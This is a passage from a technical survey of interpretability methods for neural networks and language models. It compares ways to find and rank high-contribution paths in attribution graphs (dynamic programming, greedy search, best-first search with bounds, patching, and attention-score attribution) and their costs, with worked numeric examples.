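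However, the consensus may not differ much from a single strict setting, because an edge that survives all nine combinations has to pass both the strictest node threshold and the strictest edge threshold. In a separate test, Parekh used three settings, each stricter than the last on both thresholds, so the consensus was the same as the strictest setting. That setting retained 82% of the edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama, almost the same as the consensus of the nine combinations.

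## Searching for individual high-contribution paths

A pruned graph shows which edges matter, but a path can contribute nothing even when every edge on it is strong. Suppose node m receives the vector (1, 0) from node a and (0, 1) from node b. Of two later nodes, c reads only the first entry of m and d reads only the second. All four edges carry a contribution of 1, so any rule that scores edges would treat them alike. But the paths a → m → d and b → m → c contribute nothing, because the last node does not read the entry that the first node writes. Averaging edge scores over prompts causes the same problem if a → m → c is active on half of the prompts and b → m → d on the other half.

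Even when the edge weights are single numbers, we can't read a ranking of paths directly from the graph. In the four-node graph, the edge e → f has the highest influence score, 0.66, but this score is the sum of the weights of two paths, 0.36 and 0.3. A large graph also has too many paths to multiply out one by one.

### Dynamic programming for the strongest path

If every edge weight is a single non-negative number and a path's weight is the product of its edges, we can find the strongest path in one pass over the edges. We work backwards from the output and record S(v), the weight of the strongest continuation from each node v to the output:

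S(v) = max over w of A(w, v) · S(w)

where w runs over the nodes that v has an edge to, and the output has a score of 1. In the four-node graph, g gets 0.6. Node f gets 0.36, the larger of 0.3 (directly) and 0.6 × 0.6 (through g). Node e gets the largest of 0.1, 1.0 × 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.36. If each node also records which edge gave the maximum, following these records from e gives the path e → f → g → o.

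This is the variant of backpropagation mentioned earlier, with a maximum in place of the sum. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the task is also the standard problem of finding the longest path in an acyclic graph. To find the k strongest paths, we keep the k best continuations at each node instead of only the best one. Du and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

The method works because multiplying two numbers by the same non-negative number never reverses their order. If one continuation from f is stronger than another, it stays stronger whatever came before f. A negative edge does reverse the order, so Du and colleagues store both the most positive and the most negative value at each node. If the continuations from f have weights 0.5 and −0.9, an edge of −1 into f turns them into −0.5 and 0.9, and both extremes are still available.

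They applied the method to a six-layer BERT model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs in 670 sentences. For the subject of the sentence, the strongest gradient path mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it entered the attention block. There, 76% of the gradient on these paths went through the keys. A calculation with frozen attention would leave out this part of the gradient.

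Du and colleagues treat every entry of every vector as its own node so that each edge has a single number. The strongest path is then a chain of single entries, which may carry only a small part of what one component passes to another through hundreds of entries.

### When the best continuation depends on the beginning

Dynamic programming fails if we want to rank paths by their total contribution over several inputs. Suppose node m has two continuations, and we measure their weights on two inputs:

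| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation through c | 1 | 0 |
| Continuation through d | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose a path that reaches node m can continue through c, with weights of 1 and 0 on two inputs, or through d, with weights of 0 and 0.8. The continuation through c has the larger sum. But if a path arrives at m with weights of 0.2 and 1, its total is 0.2 through c and 0.8 through d. A path that arrives with weights of 1 and 0.2 has totals of 1 and 0.16. Neither continuation is always best, so the search has to keep both, and in a deep network the number to keep can grow exponentially. The same thing can happen on a single input if the two weights apply to the two entries of a vector. Negative weights make the problem worse, because a continuation with weights of 1 and −1 gives a total of zero for some beginnings and a large total for others.

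*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a greedy search because it averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the real text. The search starts with all paths from one word to the output and, layer by layer, keeps only those through the token position that preserves the most total influence. A second round chooses between an attention head and the skip connection in each layer, which leaves a single path. Because each choice depends on a total, the search can choose a position with many weak paths over one with a single strong path.

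To check the results, Lu and colleagues compared the paths their search found for 100 words with 1,000 random alternatives each. The search's paths had more influence than nearly all of the alternatives. But the graph has at least 10^11 paths, so a path could beat 1,000 random ones and still be far from the strongest. About 75% of the choices in the second round were skip connections, consistent with the result from exact dynamic programming.

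They also set everything outside the selected paths to zero. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, the model's accuracy stayed at 96–100% when they kept whole token positions. It fell to 56–70% when they kept only the chosen head or skip connection in each layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Greedy search from the output

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) search for paths in the opposite direction, in a method called observable propagation. An observable is a weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". To score a path, they patch it using two prompts, such as one with a male name and one with a female name. They take the first component's output from the second prompt and insert it into the input of the next component on the path, leaving the rest of that input unchanged. They then recompute that component, pass its new output to the one after it, and so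 on. The score is the resulting change in the observable.

The search builds paths backwards:

1. Score all paths of a single edge and keep the best k.
2. Extend each of them backwards by one component and keep its best k extensions.
3. From these k² paths, keep the best k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the paths are long enough.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a similar search with features as nodes. The search also works backwards and keeps a fixed number of paths in each round, but it returns the paths from every round, so the result includes short ones.

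A path can drop out because its ending looks weak. Take a small linear network with inputs a and b, which both change from 0 to 1, hidden nodes p and q, and an output o. The edge weights are 3 for a → p, −2 for b → p, 1 for a → q, 2 for b → q, 2 for p → o and 1 for q → o. The contributions of the four paths are:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a → p → o | 6 |
| b → p → o | −4 |
| b → q → o | 2 |
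| a → q → o | 1 |

Greedy search with k = 1 first compares the two endings. Node p changes by 3 − 2 = 1, so patching p → o changes the output by 2. Node q changes by 3, so patching q → o changes the output by 3. The search keeps q → o, extends it back to b and returns b → q → o, with a contribution of 2. It misses the two strongest paths because they nearly cancel at p. With k = 2, it would keep both endings and find a → p → o, but in a larger network any fixed k can fail in the same way.

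Dunefsky and Cohan applied path patching to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 24-layer language model. For the observable comparing "she" with "he", one relevant path ran through three heads, in layers 6, 9 and 13. A path is more useful here than a set of important heads because we can multiply the observable back through the heads' OV matrices in order. This gives a direction in the residual stream at the start of the path, which shows what information the path reads.

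They repeated this for an observable that compares "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" with "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Many of the relevant paths began with the same heads in layers 6 and 9, and the pronoun and occupation directions had a cosine similarity of 0.966, so the model seems to use the same information about gender for both. The occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference on a test set of prompts with different names, although they had found the occupation paths using a single pair of prompts. These results support the paths the search found, but they can't show whether it missed stronger ones.

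### Testing paths after pruning

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, look for paths that many texts share. They divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 units, including the 12 heads, the MLP applied to the residual stream, and 12 units that each apply the MLP to the output of one head. Two compensation units contain what this split of the MLP leaves over, much like the remainder in jet expansions, and the pruning never removes them.

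The next step prunes the graph separately for each text. The algorithm goes through the edges layer by layer, sets each one to zero, and deletes it if the model's most likely next token stays the same. In a comparison of search settings, this condition removed about 69% of the edges, whereas requiring the ten most likely tokens to stay the same removed only 2%. The looser condition does not preserve the rest of the prediction. The pruned model's output distribution had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10 from the original's, where zero means the distributions are identical.

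The last step selects the paths for a particular skill, such as induction, which means repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. After "Generate a question with a", for example, the model predicts "question". Chen and colleagues compare this text with a version that doesn't require induction ("Generate a question with the") and with the last token alone ("a"). A path counts as an induction path for this text if it is in the pruned graph for the full text but in neither of the other two graphs. Chen and colleagues keep the paths that meet this condition in a large enough share of texts (70% for induction).

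At first, no path passed the test in more than 61% of the induction texts. Chen and colleagues then divided the texts into two clusters and continued with the one whose texts shared more paths, reasoning that the model can often guess the right word without using the skill. That is plausible, but the 70% then applies to texts selected partly because they share paths.

Removing the selected paths reduced the model's agreement with its original answers on the induction texts from 100% to 0%, while removing 500 random paths reduced it to 29%. However, removing the paths for other skills also reduced it to 8% or less, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlap between the skills. They also tested texts for a simpler skill, using information from the previous token, by removing only the induction paths that this skill didn't share. Agreement was 88%, compared with 42% after removing 100 random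 paths. The selected paths seem necessary and at least partly specific to induction, but keeping only those paths wasn't enough to reproduce the answers.

A more basic problem is that the method counts a path as present whenever all its edges survive the pruning. In our example with node m, it would count all four paths, including the two that carry nothing. Comparing texts can show that a path is associated with a skill, but it doesn't measure what the path carries.

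### Contributions along a line of inputs

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, do measure this. They choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′)

where α goes from 0 to 1. At every point on this line, they multiply the derivatives along the path. The path's contribution is the average of these products over the line, times the change in the input where the path starts:

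C = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path at x(α)) dα

The contributions of all paths add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output. Summing the contributions of all paths that start at one input gives that input's integrated gradients score. The contribution of a neuron, an edge or a whole circuit is likewise the sum over its paths. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on path influence used an equivalent definition. They add the consistent sums at every level and the search described below.

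One of their examples is a network that computes d = a + b − ab, where a node c computes the product ab. With a baseline of zero and a = b = 1, the output is 1. Patching gives different answers depending on what else we change at the same time:

| Path | Contribution | Patching only this path | Patching all other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
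| b → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The product needs both of its inputs, so removing either one removes the whole product, and adding either one alone adds nothing. Integrating along the line divides the product equally between them, and only these contributions add up to the output.

The result depends on the baseline, just as patching depends on the contrast prompt. In tests on handwritten digits, replacing the black baseline with a grey, white or average image generally left unchanged at least 80% of the strongest paths.

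### Best-first search with an upper bound

In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and this replacement brings back the problem that makes dynamic programming fail. Liu and colleagues therefore use dynamic programming only to calculate how strong a path could become.

The search builds paths forwards from the input. For a prefix, meaning the first few nodes of a path, it stores the product so far at each step t, including the input change and the weight of the step. Call this v(t). A backward pass has already found R(t), the largest absolute product that any continuation from the prefix's last node reaches at step t. No path that starts with this prefix can contribute more, in absolute value, than

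Σₜ |v(t)| · R(t)

The algorithm uses this bound as follows:

1. Put every input on a waiting list with its bound.
2. Take the entry with the highest value off the list.
3. If it is a prefix, extend it by each possible next node and put the results on the list. Use the bound for unfinished paths and the exact absolute contribution for complete ones.
4. If it is a complete path, return it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are k paths.

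In our small linear network, one step is enough. The strongest continuation from p has size 2, and the strongest from q has size 1. The bound for a is therefore 6, the larger of 3 × 2 and 1 × 1, and the bound for b is 4.

| Taken off the list | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | adds a → p (6) and a → q (1) |
| a → p | 6 | adds a → p → o (exactly 6) |
| a → p → o | 6 | returned first |
| b | 4 | adds b → p (4) and b → q (2) |
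| b → p | 4 | adds b → p → o (exactly 4) |
| b → p → o | 4 | returned second, with a contribution of −4 |

The search returns the two paths that greedy search missed. It never adds the paths from a and b together, so the cancellation at p doesn't affect it.

The result is exact because every path not yet returned belongs to exactly one entry on the list, which is either the path itself or a prefix of it. When a complete path reaches the top, its contribution is at least as large as every bound below it, so no remaining path can be stronger. The search returns paths from strongest to weakest, so we can stop at any time and still have the strongest ones. This guarantee applies to the approximation with the chosen number of steps, not to the integral itself. In one test on digit images, 64 steps gave over 90% of the top paths found with 512 steps for most images.

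### When the bounds are loose

The bound is exact in the linear example, but with several steps it can be far too high. Suppose a prefix has v = (2, 2) over two steps, and its two continuations have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest weight is 1 at each step, so the bound is 4, but each complete path contributes only 2. A continuation with weights of (1, −1) would also give a bound of 4, although it contributes nothing. If another path contributes 3, the search has to explore this prefix before it can return that path. With many such prefixes, the search could explore a large part of the graph.

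Calculating the bound separately for each step limits the problem. If a continuation has a weight of 1 at one of 64 steps and zero at the others, a single maximum for all steps would overstate its strength up to 64 times. Liu and colleagues know of no worst-case guarantee for the running time, and they don't know how tight the bounds remain in very deep networks.

The largest test used a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10^28 paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice the laptop's memory. The waiting list is shorter if all extensions of a prefix except the most promising one share a single entry. In a smaller test, this cut the list from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000, but it made the search 1.8 to 12 times slower across the tests.

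Transformers are harder to search. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full table of derivatives for GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. That matches the size for a single layer with the maximum of 1,024 tokens, since each token has 768 numbers and the table needs an entry for every pair of the resulting 786,432 numbers. A search over single neurons would therefore have to calculate derivatives as needed instead of storing them all. Grouping neurons into heads makes tight bounds harder to find.

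### What the exact contributions reveal

The exact ranking can be used to test greedy shortcuts. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers and over a billion paths, Liu and colleagues tried to find the strongest paths by choosing the most important edges in each layer. They had to list about 100 times k paths to include all of the true top k. Choosing the most important neurons instead multiplied that number by another 100. Dunefsky and Cohan's search scores partial paths, so this result is only indirect evidence about it, but cancellation can cause errors in both kinds of search.

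Such cancellation was common in these networks. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 and had 16,384 paths to the score for "3", but strong positive and negative paths nearly cancelled, so it contributed almost nothing to that score. Liu and colleagues also calculated, for each neuron in the first hidden layer, the ratio of the total size of its contributions to their net effect. This ratio was about three times higher when they added up paths than when they added up edges, because many edges already combine paths that partly cancel. Networks trained from three different random starting points gave almost the same result.

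For the neuron's 100 strongest paths, the contribution was close to the average patching effect, and the difference was much smaller than the variation caused by patching other neurons at the same time. The contributions also closely predicted the effect of patching all the positive or all the negative paths at once.

The only transformer in the experiments is ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Liu and colleagues chose two of its layers at a time and grouped the paths by which of the 12 heads they went through in each layer, or whether they bypassed the heads. This gives 13 × 13 = 169 groups, few enough to calculate the contribution of every group without a search. For layers 1 and 5, paths through a head in both layers had a small net contribution in all four image classes tested, again because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. They found similar cancellation in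 a model of the mouse retina with 256 groups of paths, where the total size of the contributions was typically about six times their net effect.

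## What is paid for not listing the paths

Summing over paths takes far less computation than listing them, but we can't tell from the total which path carried the influence or, once we take absolute values, whether the paths reinforced or offset each other. When we freeze attention, we also can't tell why a head read from one token and not another, and even a full list of paths would not show this.

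### What each method costs

In this table, N is the number of nodes, E the number of edges, L the number of layers and n the number of tokens.

| Method | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every path | each path's contribution | exponential in L |
| Multiplying layer matrices | totals between all pairs of positions | about L · n³ |
| Dense inverse | influence between all pairs of nodes | about N³, with N² memory |
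| Working backwards | influence on one output | about E |
| Building a feature graph | the edges themselves | one backward pass per active feature |
| Patching | the effect of each edge | one forward pass per edge |
| Greedy path search | k paths, not always the strongest | k tests per component in each round |

According to Chen and colleagues, a jet expansion of order k takes one forward pass and k backward passes per term. Fully expanding the blocks of GPT-2 small at order one would take about 17 million passes in each direction for a single prompt, although storing shared results would reduce this. The greedy search by Dunefsky and Cohan needs much less compute. In GPT-2 small, an edge can start at any of 157 places (144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding), so finding ten paths of four edges takes at most 157 + 3 × 10 × 157 = 4,867 tests.

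The inverse and working backwards differ mostly in how much memory they need. At 235 active features per token, the figure for the largest Haiku transcoder, a prompt of about 425 tokens would produce a graph with 100,000 nodes. A dense matrix for this graph has 10^10 entries and takes up 40 GB at four bytes per entry. The inverse needs another 40 GB unless it overwrites the original. Inverting the matrix takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or 40 seconds on a processor that performs 5 × 10^13 per second.

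The influence on one output is a vector of 100,000 numbers and takes up 0.4 MB. An acyclic graph of this size has at most 5 × 10^9 edges, and working backwards from the output uses one multiplication and one addition for each. That is 200,000 times less arithmetic than computing the inverse. We also don't need to store all the edges at once. A node's score is final by the time we reach it, so we can compute its incoming edges, use them to update the scores of their source nodes, and then discard the edges.

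Ameisen and colleagues compute the whole inverse in their pseudocode, although they need only the influence on the outputs. If pruning then keeps a tenth of the nodes, a dense matrix for those nodes takes up 0.4 GB.

Computing the edges usually takes longer than summing over the paths. The 100,000-node graph needs about 100,000 backward passes. In the image generator that Mazur and colleagues studied, 1,000 passes took about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100. At that rate, 100,000 would take almost three days. Tan and colleagues save time by packing several targets into one backward pass, using the batch dimension that normally holds separate prompts. This uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the number of targets.

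### Five seconds against eight minutes

The best-known timing comparison is between information flow routes and ACDC, the patching method that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards node by node, testing the edges into each one. It patches each edge and permanently removes it if doing so moves the output distribution away from the original by less than a threshold. Each test depends on which edges the search has already removed, so the tests can't all run at once. In one task, the order of the tests also affected the result.

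On the task with "Mary" and "John", ACDC took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 with 50 prompts from a single template. Ferrando and Voita report that their method took 5 seconds on the same task, making it 96 times faster.

Conmy and colleagues did not separate queries, keys and values in this run. Without that separation, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges by our earlier counting rules: 10,440 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. If ACDC tested each edge once, each test took about 0.04 seconds. Separating queries, keys and values gives 32,491 edges, and the search would take about 22 minutes at the same rate.

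The factor of 96 is only a rough guide. Ferrando and Voita took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper instead of running ACDC themselves. Patching and the routes are also used to answer different questions, as explained earlier.

Much of the difference comes from testing edges one at a time. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC often took hours, while edge attribution patching, which estimates the same kind of effect from gradients, ran in seconds. The paper's method was about as fast. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, then carries both through the model. It also separates a head's outputs by token position, which would take ACDC too long to be practical.

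### Expanding only the most influential nodes

If we are going to prune most of the graph, we can avoid building much of it. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues explore the nodes that look most influential and stop after a set number.

In our four-node graph, the estimates change as follows. Token e needs no backward pass because it has no incoming edges.

| Nodes explored | g | f | e | Weight stopping at unexplored features |
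|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| o, g | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| o, g, f | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0 |

After the first pass, g is ahead of f. Exploring g reveals the path from f through g, and f moves ahead. Since all shares are positive, an estimate can only rise as we explore more nodes. It can't rise by more than the weight in the last column, because any path we haven't found yet must pass through an unexplored feature, so we can use this weight to decide when to stop exploring.

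A fixed budget does not guarantee this. Suppose an output takes half its input from ten strong features with a share of 0.05 each, and the other half from 1,000 weak features with a share of 0.0005 each. The strong features take input only from tokens, but the weak ones take all of theirs from an earlier feature h. After 11 passes, we have explored the output and the ten strong features, and h is still missing even though its influence is 0.5. The only sign of this is that half of the weight stops at unexplored features.

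Mazur and colleagues allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph because tracing every feature at every position was infeasible. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Tan and colleagues reduce the graph by making its nodes larger. They first treat the whole residual stream at each layer and position as one node and discard nodes and edges with little relevance. They propose then dividing only the important parts into finer units, but their experiments stop at the coarse stage. Some of their prompts come from tests of AI agents and average 12,374 tokens. At that length, even the coarse graph has about 445,000 possible nodes for a 36-layer model, so they also prune the graph while building it.

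### Losing the path

In the four-node graph, the influence of f is 0.66, with 0.3 coming directly and 0.36 through g. A feature with a single direct edge of 0.66 would have the same influence. We can't distinguish these cases by their totals, even though removing g would eliminate more than half of the influence in the first and none in the second.

The edges of an attribution graph have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each one already sums over many sequences of attention heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain that it is hard to divide an edge among these sequences because their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. They suggest that a search might find the important ones, but they take a different approach and learn features of the residual stream at every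 layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so its attention part is a sum over single heads. The share of head h in an edge from feature s to feature t is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_OV · v_s) · α

where a_s and a_t are the features' activities, v_s and v_t are their vectors, W_OV is the head's output-value matrix, and α is its attention weight between the two positions. A layer with 12 heads gives 12 numbers per edge, compared with up to 13^10 sequences for an edge that crosses ten layers. The drawback is that effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for that particular prompt.

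Which head an edge runs through can matter a great deal. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that in both cases the features that determined the answer received much of their input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", with no clear difference that would explain the answers. But the edges ran through different heads. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input that determined where these heads attended was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

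Another option is to replace the attention layers. A 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes multi-token transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned combination of the heads' attention patterns. A feature can then carry information between positions without a chain of heads. Kamath and colleagues decided against it for now because reconstruction errors accumulated across layers.

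### Losing the sign

Suppose feature u is the only input to features p and q. p adds 2 to the output and q subtracts 2, so the two paths from u have a true total of zero. Another feature, w, adds 0.5 directly. The output is 0.5, and all of it comes from w.

| Feature | Signed contribution | Influence from absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.89 |
| p | 2 | 0.44 |
| q | −2 | 0.44 |
| w | 0.5 | 0.11 |

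With absolute values, u has eight times the influence of w. The usual 80% cut keeps u and either p or q, depending on how we break the tie. It drops the other along with w, the feature that supplied the whole output. If it keeps p, the pruned graph contains a single path, which raises the output by 2.

Keeping the signs isn't enough to fix this, because turning signed contributions into shares means dividing by their sum, which may be close to zero. If a node receives 1.01 and −1, the shares are 101 and −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* warns that repeated steps like this can give a few paths scores far larger than the logit they are supposed to explain. Its method, UNPACK, therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In our example the divisor is 1.608, so the shares become 0.63 and −0.62. These are much more stable, but they add up to 0.006 instead of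 1, so most of the credit is lost.

How much the missing sign matters depends on the question, and it seems to matter little for finding which tokens have any effect at all. The same paper compared methods on 300 ordinary sentences by deleting input tokens in order of their scores. It measured the gap in the target's probability between deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first and the highest-scoring ones first, where a larger gap is better. Information flow routes, which have no signs, scored 0.084. UNPACK and AttnLRP, which keep the signs, scored 0.085 and 0.066.

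Losing the sign matters more when we want to know which answer a token supports. In prompts with three different names, information flow routes gave the last name 7.2% of the credit whether the target was that name or another one. AttnLRP, which keeps the sign, gave it 54.5% when the target was that name and −4.3% when it was another, so only AttnLRP showed that the model was copying the name.

### Losing the reason for attention

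For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right word to copy. Induction heads find it by attending to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt". That step happens in the queries and keys, which the graph leaves out.

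The failure is worse for a multiple-choice question because the missing part is harder to guess. When asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues manually found features that were active on correct answers and showed through interventions that these features were important. They describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where attention determines the answer.

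### Attributing attention scores

Kamath and colleagues address this by expanding the attention score, the number a head computes before the softmax. The score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, with a matrix W_QK between them:

score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

Here x_q is the stream at the position doing the reading, and x_k is the stream at the position it might read from. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such pairs, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

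For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in these heads' calculation of where to attend. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

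On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because of the "correct answer" features on its tokens. Suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C confirmed that they influence the choice. How the model determines that 1945 is correct remains partly unknown because error nodes obscure the inputs that come from other tokens.

A large term in an attention score may also have no effect on the attention weights. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 5 and 4. One pair of features adds 3 to both scores, while another adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second. The first pair contributes most, but without it the scores would be 2 and 1, and the softmax would give the same weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that make one token's score higher than another's.

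*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that includes the softmax. For a given head and pair of tokens, ACC++ divides the output of every earlier component into directions that the head's query-key matrix can read. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the final attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges, and ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the components they came from.

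An earlier version of ACC++ used a linear substitute for the softmax and matched components with directions less precisely. On the names task in Gemma 2 2B, its graphs averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, compared with 87 and 215 for ACC++. Franco and colleagues also generated short descriptions of the edges automatically. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the edges had a description that fitted better than chance, but in Gemma only 31% did. These edges explain where heads attend, so they complement attribution graphs, whose edges describe what the heads carry.

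*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from known features instead. It projects a head's query onto the directions for each feature and measures how much of the attention score those directions explain and how much is left over. If two features share directions, the method attributes the overlap to the feature projected first.

UNPACK follows the query, key and value of each head together and gives each of the three a third of the credit, so it can recover the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on the Name Mover Heads, which information flow routes can't represent. In tests on 100 prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads always appeared among the Name Mover Heads' query inputs, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the key inputs only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. These ranks exclude heads in the first layer, which receive a lot of credit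 on any prompt.

Following three inputs per head also multiplies the number of paths. A path through 12 heads has 3^12 = 531,441 versions, depending on which input it uses at each head. UNPACK calculates the total for each token without listing any of them. To identify individual paths, it drops every contribution smaller than 0.001, so in a deep model it can miss a path made up of many weak contributions.

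## How concentrated contributions are

Any method that drops small contributions relies on the large ones accounting for most of the total. Kervadec and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by building subgraphs of fixed sizes with the best-first search described earlier.

### How few edges reproduce a prediction

They used ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, and 5,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The passages had 40 words on average. For each one, they extracted subgraphs of 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of all edges. They then ran the model again with every other edge set to zero and measured the total variation distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

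δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

Here v runs over the vocabulary, P is the full model's probability and P̂ is the subgraph's. If the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the subgraph gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions match.

They also measured how large a subgraph has to be to recover the likeliest tokens, up to a given share of the total probability:

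| Edges kept | What the subgraph recovers | Where its edges are |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01% | very little | almost all in the final layers |
| about 0.1% | the likeliest token | about 80% in the early and early-middle layers |
| about 1% | the top 40 to 60% of the probability | a growing share in later layers |
| above 1% | the rest, slowly | increasingly in late attention heads |

Beyond the top 10% of the probability, the subgraph's size grows exponentially with the share of the probability it covers. If going from 40% to 50% doubles the number of edges, going from 50% to 60% doubles it again.

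To see what 0.1% means, take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a passage of 50 tokens. By our earlier counting rules, its graph has 1,271,053 edges, so the likeliest token would need about 1,270 of them. Attention accounts for over 99% of all edges but only about half of the edges in a subgraph of this size. MLPs make up about 20% and residual connections 30%. (These shares, like the layer positions in the table, are for Qwen3-14B.)

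The scoring rule may explain part of this make-up, because it tends to favour MLPs and residual connections over attention. Late layers also add less relative to the size of the residual stream, so the residual connection's share is larger there. The search will tend to follow the residual connection down through the late layers and use most of its budget on early ones. The masked runs show that the selected edges are enough to recover the most likely token, but they don't show that the late layers contribute little to it.

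Kervadec and colleagues also ran the opposite test, zeroing only the attention and MLP edges in the subgraph. Removing fewer than 0.01% of edges hardly changed the model, but beyond that the error quickly became very high. Removing all these edges at once harms the model's predictions, though removing several early MLPs would probably do so on any text.

### Which predictions need more edges

Kervadec and colleagues compared passages by the area under each one's curve of error against subgraph size. A larger area means the prediction depends on more of the graph. Passages with a larger area in one model tended to have a larger area in another, with an average correlation of 0.52 between models.

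The area tended to be larger when the model was less certain. Its correlation with the entropy of the output distribution ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across the ten models, with a mean of 0.22. Some correlation is expected, because a subgraph can match a very confident prediction by getting a single token right. The area tended to be smaller when the most likely token was a common word, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.22. Kervadec and colleagues infer that small subgraphs are enough to capture simple statistics such as word frequency.

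It is unclear how this area was calculated, because the paper's text describes a logarithmic scale for subgraph size but its formula uses the size itself. On a linear scale, 99% of the axis lies above the 1% mark, so the area would mostly reflect the slow improvement in large subgraphs.

### How much depends on the method

Earlier in 2026, the same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), which described the computation in 13 models as generally dense. In OLMo 2 7B, which is in both studies, subgraphs with about 30% of the edges recovered no more than the top 20% of the probability. In the later study, subgraphs with about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token.

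The two studies differ mainly in how they chose edges. The earlier one compared the L1 length of every vector with a single threshold, while the later one divided each length by the total at its node. Vectors usually get longer with depth, so a single threshold probably includes very many late edges before it includes important early ones. The earlier study also used passages half as long.

Neither search finds the smallest possible subgraph, so both results are upper bounds. The later study shows that 0.1% of the edges can be enough for the most likely token, but a better search might find a smaller subgraph.

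Setting edges to zero is another limitation, because it gives the remaining blocks inputs unlike any in training, and the results can be misleading. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. Similarly, a subgraph may need some edges only because they supply a constant, rather than information about the text.

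Kervadec and colleagues repeated their test with a gentler form of zeroing, in which the remaining attention weights increase to make up for the removed ones, and got similar results. They haven't tested replacing edges with their average values. All the text was in English, so we don't know whether the same percentages hold for other languages.

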